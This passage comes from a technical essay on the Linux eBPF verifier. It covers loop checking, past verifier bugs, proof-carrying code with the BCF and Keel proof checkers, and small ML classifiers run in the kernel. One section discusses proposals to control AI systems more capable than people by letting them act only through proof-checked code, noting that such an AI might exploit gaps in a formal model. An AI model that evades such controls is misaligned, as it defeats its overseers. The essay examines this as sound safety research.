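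The `bpf_loop` helper avoids this by counting the passes itself. The program gives it the number of passes, up to about 8.4 million, and a function to call on each one. The verifier checks that function without simulating every call. This is the loop from Meyer and Ritchie's LOOP language with a maximum number of passes added. The disadvantage is that programmers have to move the loop body into a separate function.

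An iterator lets programmers write something closer to an ordinary loop. Each pass calls the iterator to get the next item, and the loop ends when there are none left. Because the iterator is kernel code, the verifier can assume that it will eventually run out of items. The verifier only has to simulate passes until a new one begins in a state that an earlier pass covers. *Modernizing BPF for the next 10 years* (Alden, 2024) describes iterators as the better replacement for `bpf_loop`.

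The `may_goto` instruction lets the kernel leave a loop before the loop's own condition fails. The verifier checks that the program is safe if the kernel leaves on any pass, so it can accept even a loop written as `while (true)`. In the original version, a hidden counter ended the loop after about eight million passes.

This reintroduces metering, but the program continues after the loop instead of being aborted. If a filter searches a blocklist for an address and the kernel ends the search early, the filter must not treat the address as absent.

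### Checking a thousand passes in two visits

Ordinary C loops still go through the pass-by-pass check. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, presented a prototype that avoids most of this work by finding a formula for each register that changes in a loop. SCEV stands for scalar evolution, the compiler technique behind it. If `i` increases by 1 on each pass and a pointer `p` by 8, their values after *k* passes are:

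```
i_k = i_0 + k
p_k = p_0 + 8k
```

For a loop that starts with `i = 0` and continues while `i < 1000`, the first formula gives a limit of 1,000 passes. The verifier can then check the body once, with `i` standing for any value from 0 to 999. After the increment, `i` is between 1 and 1,000, which is within the range of 0 to 1,000 already allowed at the top of the loop. Because the second visit to the top adds no new values, the verifier goes on to the code after the loop, where `i` is exactly 1,000.

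This works badly when another register changes in a way that has no such formula. The verifier then has to simulate the passes one by one, but it has only a range for `i`, so it must treat each pass as possibly the last. It therefore checks the rest of the program 1,000 times, each time with a different value in the other register, which is worse than the old method. Zingerman's prototype prevents this by counting down the remaining passes, but this means simulating each one individually again.

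He tested the prototype on 6,705 programs. The existing verifier had examined more than 10,000 instructions for 382 of them. The prototype examined less than half as many for 89 of those 382, and the largest reduction was 96%. But it also rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts, five of them because verification ran out of budget.

A more serious limitation is that the verifier could accept an unsafe program. The compiler sometimes saves a loop variable on the stack, and the prototype assumes without checking that no write through another pointer changes it there. If one does, the formula is wrong. Zingerman listed the missing check as work still to do.

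### A program that stops after 18,700 years

When the verifier follows every pass through a loop, it also bounds the program's running time. Each executed instruction corresponds to a different one that the verifier examined, so the program executes at most a million of its own instructions, not counting the work of helpers. This bound does not apply to loops whose end is determined only at run time.

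A `bpf_loop` call allows up to 2²³ passes, and the function it calls can itself call `bpf_loop`. If one innermost pass takes a nanosecond, the maximum times are:

| Nested calls | Innermost passes | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2²³ | 8 milliseconds |
| 2 | 2⁴⁶ | 19.5 hours |
| 3 | 2⁶⁹ | about 18,700 years |

Each level of nesting hardly increases the verifier's work, because the verifier does not simulate every pass. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) built a program of this kind and ran it for 800 seconds. Throughout the run it held a read lock that keeps the kernel from freeing old data, and this caused stalls. They calculated that with more nesting, and with jumps from one eBPF program to another, such a program could run for millions of years without violating the verifier's guarantee that it terminates.

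A time limit is more useful here than a count. Since 2025, `may_goto` on common processors has stopped any loop that runs for about a quarter of a second. But this only helps programs that use it, and killing an arbitrary eBPF program is difficult because it may hold locks or other kernel resources. *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs* (Alden, 2025) describes a proposal by the developer Juntong Deng to record each resource in a table when a program acquires it, so that the kernel could release everything if it had to stop the program. Readers of the article objected that releasing a lock in the middle of an update could leave the data inconsistent. The objection seems right for any program that changes shared data in several steps, and the table would not prevent the problem.

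### Errors in the verifier, and proofs about its parts

In their 2023 paper, Jia and colleagues searched the kernel's change history for security-related bugs fixed in 2021 and 2022. They found 22 in the verifier and 18 in the helper functions. The most common verifier bugs allowed access outside permitted memory (six) or leaked kernel addresses (five).

*BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025) describes several such errors. In one, the verifier accepted a program that checked that a 64-bit register was not zero and then divided by its lower 32 bits, which can be zero even when the whole register is not. In another, the verifier calculated the wrong limits for the result of a bit shift, which allowed reads and writes outside permitted memory. A third error allowed arithmetic on a pointer that might be null. This let ordinary users read and write kernel memory and ultimately take control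 of the machine.

After such cases, the kernel community became unwilling to let ordinary users load eBPF programs. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an alternative to the verifier, notes that this use is no longer pursued in practice. The verifier now mainly protects the kernel from trusted programmers' mistakes, which is a weaker requirement than stopping an attacker who searches for errors in the verifier.

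Researchers have proved correct the part of the verifier that updates intervals and known bits. If a register holds a value between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the verifier should record 12 to 16. A record of 12 to 15 would be unsound, because it leaves out 6 + 10. An update rule is sound if the result matches its new record whenever the inputs match theirs.

A tool called Agni checks this automatically. It translates the verifier's C code into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any numbers or bit patterns make a formula true. The solver looks for inputs that match their records but produce a result outside the new record. If it finds none, the rule is sound for all 64-bit numbers.

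Agni's developers applied it to 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and found 27 previously unknown bugs, which unrelated changes had since fixed. In version 5.19, the rules for some bitwise operations were unsound on their own, but a later step that reconciles intervals with known bits corrected the results. A full check once took from several hours to several weeks. By 2024 it took minutes in most cases (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024), and the developers could run Agni regularly on new kernel code. It has now verified these rules up to version 7.1-rc1, a 2026 pre-release.

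Agni's proofs did not cover a problem that Vishwanathan and colleagues addressed in November 2026. Suppose the known bits show that a register is exactly 15, while its interval is still 0 to 15. The program then branches on whether the register is at most 10. That condition is always false, but a verifier that checks only the interval follows the branch as if it were true and narrows the interval to 0 to 10. When it reconciles the interval with the known bits, it raises the lower limit to 15 and gets an interval from 15 to 10. Linux treated this contradiction as an internal error, discarded everything it had recorded about the register's value, and continued along a path that no run can take.

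Soundness allows this, because it only concerns values that can occur, and an impossible path has none. No unsafe program gets through, but the verifier may reject a valid one because it finds a supposed error on the impossible path or uses up its budget there. In one production incident, machines running Cilium restarted and the verifier rejected their valid networking programs, which cut off a whole cluster. False rejection can also be a safety problem, because a guard protects nothing if the kernel refuses to load it after a restart.

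Their remedy is for the verifier to check, before it follows a branch, whether any number matches all the records. Take the interval 7 to 9 and the bits ?10?, which allow 4, 5, 12 and 13. The range from 4 to 13 overlaps the interval, but none of the four allowed numbers lies in it. A new function, `tnum_step`, finds the next number after 7 that matches the bits, which is 12. Because 12 is greater than 9, the branch is impossible and the verifier can skip it.

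The paper proves `tnum_step` correct with an SMT solver and in Lean, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon to develop the Lean proof. Linux has adopted the function. The full test, which covers four intervals and the known bits, gave the same verdict as the standard verifier on all 5,563 test cases from the kernel and Cilium, and made checking 1.48% slower on average. It also accepted five specially written safe programs that the standard verifier rejected.

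These proofs cover an important source of past vulnerabilities, but they do not show that the whole verifier is sound. Pruning, the pointer rules and the compiler that produces machine code need separate arguments. The verifier also relies on assumptions about the running kernel. For example, it limits how much stack a program uses, but the talk *Overflowing the kernel stack with BPF* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) presented two ways eBPF programs could still overflow the kernel's stack.

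### The dispute over checking programs inside the kernel

In 2023, Jia and colleagues argued that even a perfect verifier would not make eBPF safe. eBPF programs depend on helper functions, which the verifier does not check, and developers were adding about 50 helpers every two years to make up for what the restricted language could not express. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and about a third of them could each reach more than 500 other kernel functions. The researchers crashed the kernel with a program that the verifier had accepted. The program called a helper with a structure containing a null pointer, and the verifier had checked the argument but not the pointer inside it.

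This argument is stronger than the count of verifier bugs because it would still hold if proofs about intervals improved. The restriction had moved some difficult code out of the checked program and into the trusted base.

Their second objection is that the verifier makes extra work for programmers. For the 2025 Rex paper, Jia and colleagues collected 72 changes that developers of eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and confirmed that the original programs were safe in every case. The most common change was to split a program into smaller ones, and the second most common was to get the compiler to produce code that the verifier could analyze. The developers of BMC, a cache for the Memcached database system, had to divide their code into seven programs, although two would have been natural.

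Rex replaces the verifier with Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Programmers may use only Rust's safe features and must reach the kernel through an interface the Rex developers provide. Rust allows endless loops, so Rex uses a watchdog timer to stop programs that run too long, and it cleans up the resources they held. In the developers' tests, Rex programs ran about as fast as eBPF programs. The drawback is a larger trusted base, which now includes the Rust compiler and the clean-up code.

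BeePL does more of its checking before a program runs. The language is small, and its only loops are `for` loops with a fixed limit. Its type system requires a program to handle the null case before using a pointer that a helper returns. Where the compiler cannot prove safety in advance, it inserts checks. For example, it sets the remainder of a division by zero to 0, which carries the same risk as Turner's rule that 0 / 0 = 0.

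BeePL programs are translated into C and then compiled with an extended version of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. Priya and colleagues machine-checked the proof of their extension but proved the properties of BeePL's type system on paper. They still assume, without proof, that the code that reads BeePL programs is correct.

*Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap) presents KFlex, which checks a program's use of the kernel's interface before the program runs and leaves the correctness of its own data and loops to run-time checks. A program can therefore walk through a linked list of unknown length. The Rex paper objects that KFlex largely keeps the existing verifier and so still rejects some safe programs.

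Another option is to keep the verifier but spare programmers its rejections. *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* (Solleza, Adam and colleagues, 2025) argues for small, task-specific languages whose valid programs always compile to code that the verifier accepts. This would restore some of the predictability that eBPF lost when it gave up simple textual rules, but only for programs that fit one of these languages.

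Defenders of the verifier point to how much it checks. The LWN editor daroc (2025), in *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?*, lists properties that the verifier establishes and similar systems do not, such as releasing every lock, never deadlocking and limiting memory use. A replacement has to establish these too. When researchers proposed PREVAIL, a checker with a firmer mathematical basis, the eBPF developer ecree (2019) replied that their method could not track both differences between values and the alignment of addresses, and that they had not explained how it would establish termination.

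Developers also have to improve the verifier gradually, and cannot start again with cleaner rules, because Starovoitov's documentation promises that later kernels will accept every program that earlier ones accepted. Deng, who proposed the table of resources, described run-time tracking as a temporary measure until the verifier could do the same work in advance, since a check before execution adds no overhead while the program runs.

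The two sides have moved closer together. `may_goto` already relies on the kernel to end a loop, and Zingerman's 2026 presentation mentions work by Starovoitov on an analysis that removes unnecessary run-time checks. Alden points out that most compiled languages likewise start with all the checks and remove those that the compiler can prove unnecessary. If eBPF adopted this approach generally, a program would run slightly slower, instead of being rejected, when the verifier failed to prove something about it.

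The case for replacing the verifier is strongest for large programs. Even the Rex paper describes eBPF as suitable for small, simple programs such as packet filters, which seldom run into the verifier's limits. A guard that compares a few fields with fixed values is one of these simple programs, as long as it doesn't leave the difficult part of its decision to a helper.

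## Programs that carry proofs into the kernel

The Linux verifier must establish a program's safety itself, and it rejects the program if the intervals and known bits it tracks are not enough to do so. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee proposed that the program's author supply a formal proof of safety, so that the kernel only has to check the proof. They named this method proof-carrying code.

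The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, for example that a packet filter may read only the packet and write only to its scratch memory. An author then submits machine code together with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel derives from the code a logical formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy, and it checks that the proof establishes this formula. If it does, the code can run at full speed, with no safety checks at run time.

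The kernel needs neither cryptography nor a trusted third party for this, because it doesn't matter who wrote the code or whether someone altered it on the way. Altering the code usually changes the formula that must be proved, so the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the altered code obeys the policy too. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters and found that theirs ran faster than BPF filters.

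### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is easier to check than to find. The same is true of a number's factors. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A proof is a list of steps, each of which applies one of a fixed set of rules to earlier steps. A checker goes through the list once and confirms that each step follows its rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, give the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

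The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed. Forty yes-or-no choices give about a trillion combinations. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, only about two million combinations remain. Much of the skill in finding proofs therefore lies in choosing good intermediate goals.

Because of Rice's theorem, no method can find a proof for every safe program, so the kernel still has to reject some safe programs. But the program author's tools can run for hours on a large computer and be as complicated as their developers like. An error in these tools produces a bad proof, which a sound checker rejects.

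The trusted base still includes the checker, its rules of logic, the safety policy, and the code that turns a program into a formula. An error in that code is especially troublesome because the program's author may then supply a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Two stack traces in one buffer

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, work through a safe eBPF program that the verifier rejects. The program records two stack traces, which are lists of the functions a computer is in the middle of executing. One covers the user's program and the other covers the kernel. The program packs them one after the other into a buffer of 800 bytes. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

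```
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buffer, 800)
if usize < 0, stop
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buffer + usize, 800 - usize)
```

The helper `bpf_get_stack` writes a trace at the given address, up to the given number of bytes, and returns the number it wrote or a negative error code. The second call starts where the first trace ended and may use only the space that is left:

| Length of first trace | Second write starts at | Space left | Second write ends by |
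|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The verifier correctly records that `usize` and `800 - usize` each lie between 0 and 800. But it tracks the two ranges separately and doesn't record that a later start always means a shorter write. When it adds the start and the length, it therefore gets a range of 0 to 1,600. A write up to byte 1,600 would overrun the buffer, so the verifier rejects the program.

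A proof can restore this fact by contradiction. Let *s* be the length of the first trace, *o* the position where the second write starts, and *t* the position where it ends. The formula to refute combines what holds on this path through the program with a failure of the safety check:

```
0 <= s <= 800   and   t > 800,   where t = o + (800 - s)
```

If no values make the whole formula true, the write cannot overrun the buffer. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It takes 20 of those steps to show that *o* equals *s*, because the program converts the number from 32 to 64 bits and back. Another step shows that *s* + (800 − *s*) = 800. Together, these steps show that *t* = 800, which contradicts the formula's condition that *t* > 800.

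A more powerful analysis inside the verifier could track such relations directly. Cai and colleagues consider this impractical because it would run too slowly and add too much code to the kernel.

### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

The eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF, keeps the existing verifier and requests a proof only when one of its checks fails. Sun (2025) submitted it to the Linux developers as a set of patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it goes back through the instructions that affected the problematic register and records each calculation exactly, without simplifying it to an interval. It builds a formula like the one above, pauses, and passes the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where the SMT solver cvc5 looks for a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the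 verifier continues with the more precise information.

In Sun's own example, the verifier rejects a program because of an instruction on a path that no run can take. The program shifts a 32-bit number so that its sign bit fills every position, which leaves either 0 or −1. It then masks the result with −134, which leaves 0 or −134. The program takes the path only if this value is negative and equal to −136. The verifier follows the path anyway and finds that the instruction reads a register that nothing has written to.

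In binary, −136 differs from −134 in a single digit. The verifier records which digits might be 1, but not that these digits are either all 1 or all 0. Its interval also allows −136, so comparing the interval with the known bits, as Vishwanathan and colleagues do to detect impossible paths, would not detect this one. The solver's proof that the path is impossible has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

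With BCF, Linux accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. The kernel does not have to rely on the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code; the checker has about 5,000.

Sun argues that the checker is also easier to maintain than the verifier. It has 50 rules, and a developer can add or understand one without considering the others, while a new field in the verifier's records can affect every instruction and the comparison of states used for pruning. Sun also suggests that proofs could later help with loops. The program author's tools would supply the range of states possible at the start of each pass, and the kernel would confirm that a pass starting in this range also ends in it. The kernel would then not have to simulate a thousand passes or find a formula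 for the loop variable on its own.

Starovoitov asked in reply how many different problems BCF solves. Sun's collection contained 1,588 object files (compiled programs), and many of those examined failed for similar reasons. Sun explained that many came from the same source code compiled with different settings, and that removing duplicates left 512. The question matters because if a few patterns caused most of the rejections, developers might prefer to extend the verifier to handle those patterns and leave out the proof checker.

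Cai and Nagarakatte had earlier divided the work differently in a variant called Proof-Carrying BPF, in which the compiler produces the proofs in advance and stores them in the program file, as in the 1996 design. A talk at the 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference proposed a restricted language for the certificates, based on facts specific to eBPF instead of general logic.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

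When Cai and colleagues tried to write down exactly what BCF's checker does, they found 13 bugs in it. Six were unsound rules, four were missing checks, two were memory errors, and one made the checker accept certain kinds of steps without checking them. Steps of these kinds were common even in correct proofs, making up 7.2% of the steps in one large set of certificates and one of the 33 steps in the buffer proof.

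One unsound rule simplifies a comparison of two products that share a factor *a*:

```
y × a < x × a
    becomes
y ≠ x   and   a ≠ 0   and   (y < x exactly when a > 0)
```

The rule is correct for ordinary whole numbers, because multiplying both sides by a positive number keeps their order and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. But a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a signed 8-bit number can only hold values from −128 to 127. Take *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2. On the left, 64 × 2 should be 128 but wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2 = 0, so the left side is true. On the right, 64 < 0 is false while 2 > 0 is true, so the right side is false, and the rule has replaced a true statement with a false one.

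The fix is to require the product to have at least as many bits as its two factors combined, which is 16 bits here. Cai and colleagues found the error when their attempt to prove the rule correct in Lean failed.

Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so one such rule can undermine the whole checker. In their tests, a kernel with BCF's checker accepted false certificates. Sun had earlier run the checker on its benchmark proofs with tools that detect memory errors, and they reported none. This is not surprising, because those proofs came from a solver, not from someone trying to exploit a gap in the rules. An attacker would look for certificates that ordinary tools don't produce.

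BCF moves the search for proofs out of the kernel, so a failed search does no harm. But it also makes the kernel's safety depend on 5,000 more lines of code, and even the forty-line BPF checker contained errors.

### A checker with its own proof

Cai and colleagues built Keel as a replacement. It reads the same certificates and connects to the same places in the kernel, but it comes with machine-checked proofs that it is sound, uses memory correctly, and stops within time proportional to its input size.

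They first wrote the checker as a short functional program in Lean. To prove it sound, they showed for each of the 50 rules that its conclusion holds whenever the starting formula holds. So if a certificate reaches the conclusion "false", nothing can make the starting formula true, which is what the kernel needs to establish.

The kernel cannot run Lean programs, so the researchers wrote a second version of the certificate checker in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean. They proved that this version, about 6,600 lines long, accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does, never performs an operation whose result C leaves undefined, and frees all the memory it allocates. The proof has to hold for every response the kernel might give, including a failed memory allocation, so it would fail if any line of code used newly allocated memory without first checking that the allocation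 had succeeded.

Mathematical simplifications like the faulty one above are in a separate table, and each of its 164 entries has its own proof. Cai and colleagues added 13 entries with 633 lines of Lean, without changing any C function. The proofs connecting the C code to the Lean version took 52,398 lines, and the proofs of the time and memory bounds took 12,863. Together, that is about ten lines of proof for each line of C.

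They compared the two checkers on Sun's collection of programs and certificates:

| | BCF's checker | Keel |
|---|---|---|
| Programs loaded, of 1,588 object files | 1,226 | 1,226 |
| Certificates accepted, of 1,891 | 1,522 | 1,538 |
| Median time for the largest 1.4% of certificates, in the kernel | 110 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Peak memory for the median certificate | 10 KB | 13 KB |

The two kernels gave the same verdict on every object file. Keel accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker had rejected because it could not evaluate some operations. Keel also processed 64 million randomly altered certificates without crashing, hanging or leaking memory.

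In the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall. Most certificates are small and take about 12 or 13 microseconds to check with either. Keel does better on large ones because it stores each expression only once. It can then test whether two expressions are equal by comparing two numbers, while BCF's checker has to compare them piece by piece.

### Budgets as a proof of termination

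A proof checker in the kernel must also finish quickly, or someone could freeze the machine with a small certificate that takes hours to check. Proving a time limit for Keel directly would be hard because it stores its expressions in a hash table. The table's speed depends on how often entries land in the same slot, and an attacker can choose the entries.

Cai and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the checker two budgets, one for work and one for memory. Each starts at a fixed amount per byte of input, plus a constant. The work budget operates roughly like this:

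```
before a loop of k passes:
    if work < k, reject the certificate
    work = work - k
```

The checker also pays before it adds an expression, allocates memory, or tries another place in the hash table. The proof then shows that for every function

```
time taken <= R × (work spent) + a constant
```

where *R* is the most time that one unit of work can pay for. The budget never rises and cannot fall below zero, so the total time is at most proportional to the size of the input. This holds even if every entry in the hash table collides with another, because each collision costs at least one unit.

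The budget serves as the decreasing measure in a termination proof, much like Turner's step counter. The programmer adds this measure to the code instead of having to find one in the algorithm, so the proof can ignore most of what the algorithm does.

Keel rejects a program if checking its certificate exhausts the budget, so the worst outcome is that the kernel refuses a safe program. None of the 1,891 certificates exhausted its budget, and removing the counters made the ten largest only 2% faster to check. The same approach would suit a guard on payments if refusing a legitimate payment does less harm than approving a bad one.

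### Proofs that an AI helped to write

Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems. Under their direction, two AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, helped write the proofs about soundness, memory and time, and much of the code for the Lean checker and the C version. The tools also compared BCF's code with the specification, and the researchers confirmed each bug separately, for example with a failed proof or a test certificate.

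Nobody has to trust the AI tools for the proofs to be valid, because Lean checks every step. People still have to judge whether the theorems state the right properties, because Lean checks only whether they are proved correctly. They also have to trust the C compiler, the 268-line program that prints the C code, the researchers' description of how the kernel's functions behave, and the part of the Linux verifier that builds the formula. If the verifier leaves a possible overflow out of the formula, Keel can accept a valid proof that does not make the program safe.

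Proofs of this size used to be a major obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues) still describes large software proofs as highly manual work, and uses language models to automate the search for them. Keel suggests that the effort required is falling fast for programs of a few thousand lines, though the researchers still had to break the problem into theorems and lemmas that the tools could prove.

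### Letting powerful AI act only through proved code

Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this difference to control AI systems that may be more capable than people. They propose letting a powerful AI act only through code that carries a proof that the code is safe. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Even a very intelligent system cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, so people would not need to understand the AI's reasoning or know its intentions.

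They would extend this to hardware, so that processors run only code with a suitable proof, and machines that make DNA fill only orders with a proof that the product is safe. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so most deployed programs would be ordinary code. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would extract what the network had learned as code. In a toy example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, researchers trained a network to add numbers, automatically turned it into a Python program, and proved a version of the program correct for all numbers.

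Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AI at or beyond the human level. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which every statement that is true in all models has a proof. They reason that if a finite computer's safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find it. But the theorem does not guarantee that a proof is short enough to find or check. It also applies only to a formal description of the computer, and an attacker may exploit something the description leaves out.

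*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods. Each needs a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI's actions, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it fails. The AI can be a black box if its outputs pass this check.

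In the buffer example, both the model and the specification are simple. The model is 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which processors are built to follow, and the specification is that no write goes past byte 800. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the task becomes much harder in open-ended settings. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example, would require both a definition of harm that covers disputed cases and a detailed model of what people might do with the advice.

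Critics consider this the decisive problem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter of the approach, quotes a critic on the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require perhaps a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

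Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, it only has to include everything that might happen. For example, a model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Nobody can predict people's behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. A monitor would compare the model with what happens during operation and switch to a more cautious controller if they diverge.

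The guarantee can also be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A proof about *n* steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only about 37% if it is one in a thousand. This is one reason supporters favour approving an AI for short periods and rechecking it before each new one. Someone still has to justify the value of *ε* with evidence about the world.

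The supporters' best general argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. But a model that allows for every possibility can be too broad to prove a safe program safe, as the range 0 to 1,600 was in the buffer example. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology. If the model allows people to react to a message in almost any way, the system may be unable to approve any message. If it excludes some reactions, the guarantee depends on having excluded the right ones.

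In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps, and they wanted people to stay responsible for the specification. By November 2026, AI tools were doing a large part of both steps for Keel. But Keel's specification, that a checker should accept a certificate only if a given formula has no solution, was unusually easy to state. Some specifications need a definition of harm or a model of how people behave, and faster proofs do not provide either.

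The two sides disagree least about software security. Tegmark and Omohundro list it among the first tasks to tackle, because a rule such as "nobody gains access without valid credentials" is fairly easy to formalise. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Some guard code can be verified in this way. A developer can specify and prove that a guard never lets an agent pay out more than 1,000 dollars a day, but proving that the money never goes to a fraudster would require facts about the recipients that the guard does not have.

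## Small learned classifiers written as checkable kernel programs

Fraud and network attacks have no exact definition, so developers often train a classifier on past examples to detect them. If the classifier decides what to block, the monitor is itself a learned system. Developers can still write it in a restricted language if it is small enough, because a fixed-size decision tree or neural network does a limited amount of work on each input and needs no open-ended loop. Since 2021, several research groups have run such classifiers inside eBPF, mostly to detect network attacks.

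### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "packet length ≤ 400", ending at a leaf that gives the classification. Bachl, Fabini and Zseby (2021), in *A flow-based IDS using Machine Learning in eBPF*, trained a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and a depth of at most 10. The tree classifies each packet using the packet's own features and averages over its flow, the packets exchanged so far between the same two endpoints. On CIC-IDS-2017, a public collection of labelled normal and attack traffic, its accuracy was 99%.

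A program can store a tree as a few arrays and walk through it like this:

```
node = 0
repeat up to 10 times:
    if node is a leaf, leave the loop
    if x[feature[node]] <= threshold[node]
        node = left[node]
    else
        node = right[node]
return verdict[node]
```

The verifier can easily follow ten passes. A harder restriction is that eBPF has no floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions. If a tree's inputs are whole numbers, the developer can round every threshold down without changing the tree's results, because a whole number is at most 6.5 exactly when it is at most 6. Bachl and colleagues also needed averages, so they stored each number as a 64-bit integer with 16 bits for the fraction. They replaced the standard deviation, which needs a square root, with the mean absolute deviation.

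*When eBPF Meets Machine Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree of depth 14 for a different task. Its system, O2C, isolates a vulnerable part of a running kernel so that an attacker who takes over that part cannot write to the rest. O2C has no record of the objects that part created before isolation began, so the tree infers each object's type from its contents. The tree identified the exact type in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the part of the kernel. An unrestricted random forest, which combines many trees, did about as well, and an unrestricted neural network did worse.

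O2C's decision tree could be written in existing eBPF, but its isolation required four new helper functions. All four are part of the trusted base, and one can change the processor's registers.

### Neural networks in whole numbers

Each unit of a neural network multiplies its inputs by trained weights and adds up the results. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. In *Real-Time Intrusion Detection and Prevention with Neural Network in Kernel using eBPF*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues convert the weights to integers by multiplying them by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and rounding. A weight of 0.3 becomes 19,661, and an input of 5 becomes 327,680. Multiplying the two and dividing by 65,536 gives 98,305, which represents 1.50002 instead of the exact 1.5.

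Their network has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is at best 1, was 0.934 before the conversion and 0.933 after it. An 8-bit version scored only 0.518.

A network can keep most of its accuracy with 8-bit weights. In *On Practicality of Kernel Packet Processing Empowered by Lightweight Neural Network*, Hara and Sasabe converted a network with twelve inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units to 8-bit weights, and its F1 score fell only from 0.962 to 0.952. The loss seems to depend on the features and the rounding method, so developers have to test the integer version itself.

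Some designs avoid part of the arithmetic. Brodzik, Malec-Kruszyński and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Detection Using Machine Learning in the Linux Kernel*, built a 113-parameter network that detects programs encrypting a user's files. The original network ends with a sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when its input exceeds zero, so the eBPF version leaves it out and tests the input directly. *LearnedCache* (Qi, 2026) divides each of nine features into up to ten ranges and gives each range its own weight, so the score is a sum of nine stored weights and no feature has to be multiplied by a weight. Qi's program chooses which file data to drop from memory, but the same technique would work in a monitor.

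### How large a network fits

A network with 16 inputs, 32 hidden units and 2 outputs needs 16 × 32 + 32 × 2 = 576 multiply-adds. At four instructions each (two loads, a multiplication and an addition), that makes 2,304 instructions, far below the verifier's limit of one million. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiply-adds. Written out without a loop, that is about four million instructions, four times the limit.

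Four instructions per multiply-add is a realistic estimate. *Practicality Analysis of eBPF/uBPF-based Network Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Hara and Kasahara) reports 5,769 instructions for a program containing a network with twelve inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, of which 449 collect information about the flow. If the network has two outputs, the other 5,320 come to about 3.6 instructions per multiply-add.

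But the verifier can reject even a small network. The one that Zhang and colleagues built needs 1,280 multiply-adds, or roughly 5,000 instructions by the same estimate, and the verifier still rejected it for exceeding the million-instruction limit. A likely reason is that each ReLU is a choice between two paths. If the verifier cannot merge the paths, 32 units produce up to 2³² combinations, about four billion. Computing ReLU without a branch, by using the number's sign bit to build a mask that sets negative values to zero, would avoid this growth in paths.

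Zhang and colleagues instead split the network into a chain of programs, one for each layer and each ReLU step. Each program ends with a tail call, a jump to another eBPF program that does not return, and the verifier checks each one against a separate budget. The kernel limits the length of the chain, so the classifier still terminates. Given this limit and those on stack space, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a chain can hold 17 layers of up to 64 units, or about 70,000 weights. Large language models have billions.

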